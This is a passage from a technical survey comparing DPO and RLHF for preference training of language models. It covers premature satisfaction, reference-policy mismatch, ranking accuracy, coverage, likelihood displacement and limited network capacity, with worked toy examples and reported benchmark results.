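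*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "premature satisfaction". In the paper's example, β = 1, δ_ref = −3 and training has raised δ to −1. The rejected response is still 2.7 times as likely as the preferred one, but the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12.

With β = 0.1, the weight in their example would be 0.45, so training would hardly have slowed. The problem becomes serious for larger reference ratios. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* proves that DPO has reversed a wrong ranking only once the loss on the pair is at or below

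−log σ(βc),

where c is the log of the reference policy's odds in favour of the rejected response. Training starts at a loss of 0.69. For odds of 100 to 1, the loss must fall to 0.49, and the weight at that point is 0.39. If c = 47, the loss must fall to 0.009, and the weight is also about 0.009.

Whether this slowing is a defect depends on the labels. If annotators really split 60 to 40, the opposing gradients cancel at an optimum where B is still ahead, so stopping there is correct under the objective. If everyone prefers A, the loss keeps pushing the policy towards A and the small weight only delays the reversal, but developers may stop training long before it happens.

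Like the reference policy, uneven numbers of comparisons per pair can reverse a preference. Gopalan and colleagues give a toy example with three answers and a policy with only one adjustable parameter. With 50 comparisons of one pair and five of each of the other two, DPO put the answers in the wrong order and reduced the average reward below its starting value. With ten comparisons of each pair, it raised the average reward. The policy couldn't fit all three preferences, so the most frequent comparison had too much influence.

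### Reducing the influence of the reference policy

Yuan and colleagues propose HyPO, which replaces δ_ref with zero in the DPO loss whenever the reference policy favours the rejected response, and otherwise leaves the loss unchanged. If we fit HyPO to the 60–40 split in the example, the optimal policy is about ten times as likely to write A as B. Yuan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on two benchmarks of open-ended requests, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. However, HyPO's optimal policy no longer maximises reward minus the original KL penalty.

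Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), the method of Yang and colleagues, starts from the RLHF objective and adds γ times the average δ over the preference pairs, where γ is a positive number. This rewards the policy directly for making preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. After an approximation, the loss for one pair becomes

−log σ( β(δ − δ_ref) − γ[1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

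With the extra term, the gap must be wider before the gradient fades. Yang and colleagues prove that a large enough γ makes the optimal policy favour the preferred response on every pair in the dataset. No policy can do this if the dataset labels the same pair both ways, and the method enforces mistaken labels as firmly as correct ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that CPO may amplify biases in the data.

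If the tokens in a 100-token response have a typical probability of one half, 1/π_ref is about 10^30. With the paper's γ of 0.25, the extra term in the formula would be far larger than the other terms, and every pair would have a weight of 1 throughout training. The experiments presumably rescaled the probabilities, for example by length, but the derivation doesn't include this step.

The main experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on a version of UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers with those of a baseline model, CPO had a length-controlled win rate of 26.6% and DPO had 25.1%. On Arena-Hard, CPO scored 32.6% and DPO scored 28.9%. CPO's advantage over SimPO, which scored 30.0% on Arena-Hard, is within the margins of error.

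In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues deliberately made the reference policy worse by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from part of the dataset. They then ran DPO and CPO on the remaining pairs with their correct labels.

| Share of data used to corrupt the reference | Pairs that violate the condition | DPO, length-controlled win rate | CPO, length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
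| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

These large differences are good evidence that DPO depends on a decent reference policy. They don't show that DPO and RLHF have different optima, because the experiments include no RLHF run. The reference-ratio formula predicts that an RLHF policy with the same corrupted reference and the same β would also inherit the reference's faults.

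Yang and colleagues also tested a version of DPO that, like HyPO, ignores the reference policy when it favours the rejected response. It had a length-controlled win rate of 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO. They used a newer GPT model as the judge than in their main experiment and didn't report standard DPO's score under the same conditions, so this result doesn't contradict the improvement Yuan and colleagues found.

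### How often models rank pairs correctly

*Ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. It differs from the accuracy of the implied reward, which compares each response's probability with its probability under the reference model. According to Yuan and colleagues, earlier work found that after DPO, ordering responses by probability and by implied reward gives the same result only about half the time.

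In 2024, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* reported ranking accuracies below 60% for most of the preference-trained models it tested on common datasets. It also calculated the accuracy each model would have at the exact optimum, given the annotators' choice shares. The table shows the results on AlpacaFarm's validation data. The last column uses the median over a range of β values.

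| Model | Actual accuracy | Actual, adjusted for length | Accuracy at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 54% | 99% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 53% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 54% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 53% | 99% |

If these estimates are right, the exact optimum would rarely favour the less preferred answer, and most of the errors come from imperfect training or from differences between the training and test data. A training experiment also suggests this. When a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model reached its lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly. Further training corrected more of them, but only well after the model had begun to overfit.

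More recent measurements are less favourable to the optimal policy. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs violate their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, so the RLHF-optimal policy would rank them wrongly. Yuan and colleagues found that the reference policy favours the rejected response in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs, even after a round of preference training with SimPO.

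The estimates for the optimum differ so much mainly because they assume different strengths of preference. The 2024 calculation treats unanimous annotators as almost certain, which produces a very large factor in the formula. Yang and colleagues report an average Δr/β of 0.20, so the average reward gap is only 0.02. With a gap that small, annotators would choose the better response about 50.5% of the time. This is implausibly close to guessing, and the small gap may just reflect the scale of the reward scores.

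A stronger preference would still leave many violations, because the reference log-odds have a standard deviation of 47, or a factor of about 10^20 in the odds. If the log-odds are roughly normally distributed, a reward gap of 1 on every pair would reduce the violation rate only to about 37%, and a gap of 2 to about 30%.

Much of this spread probably comes from response length. Longer responses usually have lower probabilities, and annotators tend to prefer them, which helps explain why the raw accuracies in the table are below 50%. Adjusting for length brings the accuracies slightly above 50%, but models don't sample from length-adjusted probabilities, so it isn't clear how the adjusted figures relate to their behaviour.

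A model can also rank a pair of answers wrongly and still usually give users the better kind of answer, because ranking accuracy compares particular strings of text, not what users care about, which is what the answers say. Suppose a model can explain the cold-water method in 1,000 different ways, each with a probability of 0.06%, and recommends bleach in one fixed sentence with a probability of 10%. The bleach sentence is 167 times as likely as any single cold-water answer, but users get cold-water advice six times as often as the bleach recommendation.

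The 2024 experiments also compared ranking accuracy with win rate, using GPT-4 to judge the Pythia model's answers to 500 prompts. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the model moved further from the reference policy, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell, although the loss on held-out pairs was still declining. Forcing the policy to rank every recorded pair correctly can therefore make its own answers worse.

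## What a finite set of comparisons leaves open

If annotators follow Bradley-Terry and unlimited data cover every response, their choices determine the reward up to an additive constant for each prompt, and that constant has no effect on the policy. Real datasets often contain only one comparison per prompt, which leaves much more of the reward undetermined, and most of what is missing does affect the policy.

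### Responses as points and comparisons as links

The possible responses to a prompt can be drawn as points, with a line between any two that annotators have compared. Two responses belong to the same group if a path of lines connects them. Each line adds a term to the likelihood, and that term depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Adding the same number to every reward in one group therefore leaves the likelihood unchanged. With k groups, k such shifts can be chosen independently.

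With only one group, this is the prompt-specific shift. But joining n responses into one group takes at least n − 1 compared pairs, and with several groups, different shifts can change the optimal policy. Suppose annotators compare cold water with bleach, choose cold water 88% of the time, and never see the dry cleaner. Cold water's reward must then be 2 points higher than bleach's, but any reward for the dry cleaner fits the choices perfectly. If bleach has a reward of 0, β = 1 and all three responses are equally likely under the reference policy, the optimal probability of the dry cleaner is 0.6% if its reward is −3, 24% if it is 1 and 98% if it is 6.

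In general, the data can determine the relative probabilities of responses within a group, but not the group's total probability. If annotators have compared only one pair out of N possible responses, each of the other N − 2 responses is its own group.

Even within a group, the fitted gap can be infinite when one response always wins, and a finite sample leaves the other gaps uncertain. A small β magnifies that uncertainty. If 73 of 100 annotators choose one response, a 95% confidence interval for the reward gap runs from about 0.55 to 1.44. With β = 0.1, the corresponding interval for the change in the policy's odds runs from a factor of about 250 to 1.7 million.

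RLHF lacks the same information, because its reward model learns from the same comparisons. In both methods a neural network fills the gaps, since its parameters affect many responses at once. How well it fills them depends on the network and the training procedure, which the annotators don't control.

### Moving probability to answers nobody judged

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* shows that multiplying the probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same factor M leaves the DPO loss unchanged. Both log-ratios change by log M, so the difference between them, which determines the loss, stays the same.

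Suppose the reference policy gives cold water and bleach 45% each and all other answers 10% in total. One trained policy gives cold water 79%, bleach 11% and the rest 10%. Another gives cold water 0.79%, bleach 0.11% and the rest 99.1%. Both have the same DPO loss on the comparison between cold water and bleach. Their KL divergences from the reference policy are about 0.3 and 2.2, so the KL penalty in RLHF's second stage would penalise the second policy much more. DPO also uses the penalty's coefficient, β, but applies it only to the two recorded responses.

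*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves a stronger result, assuming that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy can set each response's probability separately. In the limit where the DPO loss reaches its minimum, every rejected response has a probability of zero, but the preferred responses only need a probability above zero. A policy that almost never produces any of the preferred responses can therefore be optimal. The choice of β can slow the approach to such a policy, but no positive β rules it out.

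They also work out which texts gain probability in a toy model that picks each word independently and ignores word order. In this model, an upper bound on the preferred answer's probability falls throughout training. The probability moves to texts that repeat the word most over-represented in the preferred answer compared with the rejected one.

For instance, suppose a model ignores context and its vocabulary is the five words in "blot with cold water" and "blot with hot water", all equally likely at first. Training on a preference for the first sentence makes "cold" more likely and "hot" less likely. The probability of the preferred sentence starts at 0.16% and rises slightly, but it has fallen to 0.007% by the time the sentence's odds against the rejected one have grown 400-fold. By then, the probability of "cold cold cold cold" has reached 57%. With β = 0.1 the loss is still 0.44, so training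 would continue. Real language models use context, which makes this kind of collapse less likely, but the loss does not rule it out.

### Why preferred answers become less likely

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied this fall in real models. They call it *likelihood displacement* when the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss. The displacement is benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

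In their simplest experiment, each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and each answer was one token long. After fine-tuning on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time and averaged the results over ten prompts. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, but much of the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes". When they trained the same model to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the tokens that gained included "No" and "Never". Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and made "Yes" more likely. Earlier papers had attributed displacement to long answers, conflicts between training examples or a lack of capacity, but it occurred here without any of them.

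This happens because of how a model scores tokens. Each token z has a vector W_z, and its score is the inner product of W_z with h, a vector representing the text so far. If we ignore changes to the token vectors, a DPO step moves h in the direction W_w − W_l, the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. The score of any other token z therefore changes in proportion to the inner product of W_z with that difference. When the two answers have similar meanings, the shared meaning cancels, and the remaining difference may have little to do with why people preferred one of them.

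Suppose each token vector has two numbers, one for agreement and one for how common the word is in everyday speech. "No" is (−2, 1), "Never" is (−2, −1) and "Yes" is (2, 2). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, 2), which has no agreement component. A step in that direction raises the score of "No" by 2, lowers that of "Never" by 2 and raises that of "Yes" by 4. If "No" starts at 85%, "Never" at 10% and "Yes" at 5%, two such steps leave "No" at 24% and "Yes" at 76%. The loss falls throughout because the probability of "Never" drops much faster than that of "No".

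For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's internal vectors. H_w is the sum of the vectors h at each position of the preferred answer, and H_l is the same sum for the rejected answer. The score is the inner product of H_w and H_l minus the squared length of H_w. They ran DPO on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. Preferred answers lost more probability when the scores were higher, and gained probability when the scores were lowest. The edit distance between the two answers didn't predict the outcome.

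The most worrying result came from an experiment that trained models only to refuse unsafe requests. The model wrote two answers to each request, and a refusal was preferred to a non-refusal. A reward model broke ties. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so most pairs taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. On the training requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell similarly on new requests.

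The models had written these answers themselves before training began, so collecting comparisons on a model's own answers is not enough to prevent the problem. Training on the 5% of pairs whose answers were least similar, by a length-adjusted score, raised the refusal rate. Adding a term that directly rewards the preferred answers, as in supervised fine-tuning, also raised it, but by less. *SLIME* includes such a term and also penalises very low probabilities for the tokens of rejected answers, since those answers often contain good grammar and partly correct reasoning. These terms limit how much probability can move away from the recorded answers, but they provide no information about which unrecorded answers are good.

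The objective itself can also require displacement. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses whose features are evenly spaced along a line, and a policy whose scores depend linearly on those features. In the jumper question, the three responses could be bleach, the dry cleaner and cold water, in that order, with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives each a third. If annotators compare only the first two and choose the dry cleaner 73% of the time, the policy must score cold water as far above the dry cleaner as the dry cleaner is above bleach. The dry cleaner's probability falls from 0.33 to 0.24, bleach's falls to 0.09, and cold water's rises to 0.67, although no one has judged it. These probabilities are the true optimum if the rewards are 0, 1 and 2. If the third response had been to boil the jumper, with a reward of −5, the same data and features would have produced the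 same probabilities.

Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in ordinary instruction following, where DPO usually improves models. Their refusal experiment concerns a case where the model can represent two answers similarly and the alternative to both is harmful.

### Coverage and fresh samples

*Coverage* describes how well the responses in the data represent those a trained policy might produce. Song and colleagues measure it by the largest value of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), assuming the compared responses come from the reference policy. They prove that DPO requires this ratio to be bounded for every policy it might learn, whereas RLHF requires a bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

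Their proof uses three responses, one of which the reference policy never produces. Suppose that one is the dry cleaner, and that DPO's fitted rewards for cold water and bleach are both only 0.1 too low, so the gap between them is exactly right. With β = 1, the probabilities of cold water and bleach then add up to 90%, and the dry cleaner gets the remaining 10%. With β = 0.1, it gets 63%. The KL divergence is infinite in both cases because the reference policy gives the dry cleaner zero probability.

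RLHF avoids this outcome if the reward model's scores are bounded. If every score lies between −R and R, the optimal policy's KL divergence is at most 2R/β. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same way if the unseen response's score were unbounded. However, developers often clip or normalise scores.

For each method, they bound the shortfall from the best achievable objective by a constant multiple of C√ε, where ε is the average squared error of the fitted reward on the reference policy's responses. C is the largest ratio over all policies for DPO, and over the nearby policies for RLHF. These bounds are of little use for actual language models because C can be extremely large, even for RLHF. If the reference policy writes a particular 100-token answer with probability 10^−30, a policy that writes it one time in ten has a KL divergence of only about 7, but a ratio of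 10^29. The more useful part of the argument is that reinforcement learning samples from the current policy, so the KL penalty applies to whatever the policy has begun to write.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing sets of solutions. They prove that every policy PPO can reach through a fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO can't reach every policy that minimises it. In their counterexample, the reference policy produces each of two responses half the time and never produces a third. The data contain one comparison, in which the first response is preferred to the second. A policy that produces the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time minimises the DPO loss. PPO can't reach this policy because the KL penalty rules out the third response.

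The counterexample requires the reference policy to give the third response zero probability, which DPO's derivation rules out and language models don't normally do. If that probability were even slightly above zero, an unrestricted reward model could fit the single comparison and also give the third response an enormous score. PPO would then reach the same bad policy. In practice, RLHF is protected because its reward models rarely give such extreme scores.

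Xu and colleagues illustrated this by training small networks on a task with eight prompts and eight responses, where the comparisons covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some uncovered responses too highly, but PPO kept their probabilities low and found the optimal policy. On larger models, carefully tuned PPO beat DPO on every task they tried, from dialogue to competitive programming.

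Song and colleagues tested a way to use fresh samples without labelling them or using a reward model. Their Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO, unrelated to the method of that name by Yuan and colleagues) combines the DPO loss with a KL penalty on responses that the current policy writes during training. On summaries of Reddit posts, a 2.8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 50.5% with HyPO and 44.4% with DPO, as judged by GPT-4. The KL divergence was 49 with HyPO and 69 with DPO. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and 30.7% with HyPO. The penalty discourages the policy from moving towards unjudged answers but provides no information about them. HyPO still had a lower win rate on the summaries than PPO.

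### How well implied rewards generalise

Every method has to extrapolate to responses that nobody has judged, so its accuracy on them matters. According to Yang and colleagues, Lin and colleagues showed in 2024 that DPO's implied reward generalises significantly worse than an explicit reward model when the test data differ from the training data.

Shi and colleagues attribute this to a difference in what the two networks have to learn. A reward model scores a finished answer. A policy has to choose each token before the rest of the answer exists, so its implied reward must also reflect how the answer is likely to continue. Suppose the reference policy has begun an answer with "Use", and will continue with "bleach" (reward 0) nine times in ten and "cold water" (reward 2) otherwise. With β = 1, the correct value of "Use" is log(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7.39) = 0.49. If the probabilities were reversed,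 it would be 1.91, so the policy would have a different target to learn even though the rewards are the same.

DPO may therefore have to learn a complicated function even when the underlying reward is simple. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which the reward of the first token depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, the best estimator they consider recovers the reward with an error of order k log d/n, while every estimator of DPO's implied reward has an error of at least order d/n. They cite a finding that effective reward models use about 4% to 8% of their features. With 4,096 features and 5% in use, the second error would be about 2.4 times the first, ignoring constants.

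The theorem doesn't show that RLHF with a practical estimator beats DPO. The best estimator is hard to compute in high dimensions, and for the practical alternative the paper proves only an error bound of order √(k log d/n). That bound is larger than d/n at the sample sizes where the paper proves DPO's lower bound.

Shi and colleagues' experiment gives more direct support. They trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from a safety dataset, either as a reward model or with DPO. The explicit reward models predicted preferences better than the DPO models, particularly when data were scarce. They also cite a 2026 paper by Razin and others that reports the same finding for newer Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

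If explicit reward models generalise better, DPO could learn from one. Fisch and colleagues train a reward model first and then fit the policy with the loss

( [r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)] − [r̂(x,y1) − r̂(x,y2)] )²,

where r is the reward model's score and r̂ is the policy's implied reward. They call this *distillation*. Like IPO, it gives each pair a finite target. The reward model can also score pairs that no annotator has compared, which adds links between the groups of responses. Those links are only as good as the reward model's guesses.

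They tested distillation on summarisation data that they had deliberately biased for or against length. A separate reward model, which tended to favour longer summaries, supplied the labels and the final scores. When at least half of the training pairs favoured the shorter summary, distillation scored significantly higher than DPO and IPO. The best version in this setting used five reward models with different length biases, so the policy could learn from some that didn't share the bias of its own data. The gain was much smaller on a dataset of helpful dialogue without added bias. With a Gemini model as the judge, the five-model version beat the fine-tuned starting model in 65.8% of comparisons, and DPO beat it in 64.2%.

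### When the network cannot represent the optimum

Even unlimited Bradley-Terry data can't help DPO find an optimal policy that the network is unable to represent. DPO then settles for the closest reward the network can express, which Gopalan and colleagues show is the one that minimises

Σ (number of comparisons of the pair) × KL(true choice probability ‖ predicted choice probability),

summed over all pairs. If the network can represent the true reward, every term can be zero and the numbers of comparisons don't matter. Otherwise they decide which errors DPO accepts.

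Their three-response example, in which uneven comparisons made DPO reverse a preference, applies exactly to the jumper question. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the dry cleaner, cold water and bleach probabilities in the ratio e^θ : e^(−θ) : 1. It can make the dry cleaner more likely than bleach only by making cold water less likely than bleach. The table shows the optimum for different data, with rewards of 1 for the dry cleaner, 2 for cold water and 0 for bleach, and β = 1.

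| Training | Dry cleaner | Cold water | Bleach | Average reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, only dry cleaner against bleach | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| DPO, only cold water against dry cleaner | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| DPO, only cold water against bleach | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally often | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
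| RLHF with an accurate reward model | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1.42 | 1.15 |

In the second row, annotators correctly prefer the dry cleaner to bleach, and DPO matches their choices perfectly. The policy is still worse than before training, because the network can only match those choices by also making the best answer less likely. RLHF does best by the measure in the last column because it learns the rewards separately, then searches for the value of θ that maximises the objective.

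The reference policy covers all three responses equally, so good coverage doesn't guarantee a good DPO policy. This is consistent with the theorem by Song and colleagues, which also assumes that the implied reward is nearly correct. The network here can't represent such a reward.

When a network is limited, more reward functions also lead to the same policy. If β is large and the policy can change only slightly, the best θ depends only on the gap between cold water and the dry cleaner. Bleach's reward then has no effect on RLHF, but comparisons with bleach can still move DPO's θ in the wrong direction. Gopalan and colleagues use this to design AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable correction to the implied reward of each recorded response. A penalty discourages corrections that would change the RLHF policy. In this example, the corrections can account for the errors on bleach, so θ can fit the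 gap between cold water and the dry cleaner.

Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.4% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, before preference training. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When the training pairs were made from MMLU-Pro questions and the model was tested on the remaining questions, it scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO's gains over DPO are large, but the main experiments don't include RLHF, so they don't show whether AuxDPO reaches the policy it was designed to imitate.

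In RLHF, the reward model can be too limited as well as the policy. Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO match when both networks are adequate, and also compare them when one or both are too limited, again with unlimited data. If only the policy is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO has the advantage because RLHF optimises the wrong reward. If both are too limited, either method can do better, but they perform equally well when the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as the policy. In that case, online DPO can beat both because it learns from the responses the policy currently writes. But online DPO can't always make up for a policy that is too limited when RLHF has an accurate reward model.

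To test these predictions, they trained GPT-2 models to give harmless answers. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and limited the reward model by training only its last part. With an accurate reward model and a limited policy, RLHF did better than online DPO. With a limited reward model, online DPO did better, whether or not they also limited the policy.

Shi and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that DPO beat PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' film-review experiment probably because the reward model was too weak. That may explain the result when PPO used a learned reward model, but not why DPO also beat PPO when PPO had the true sentiment scores.
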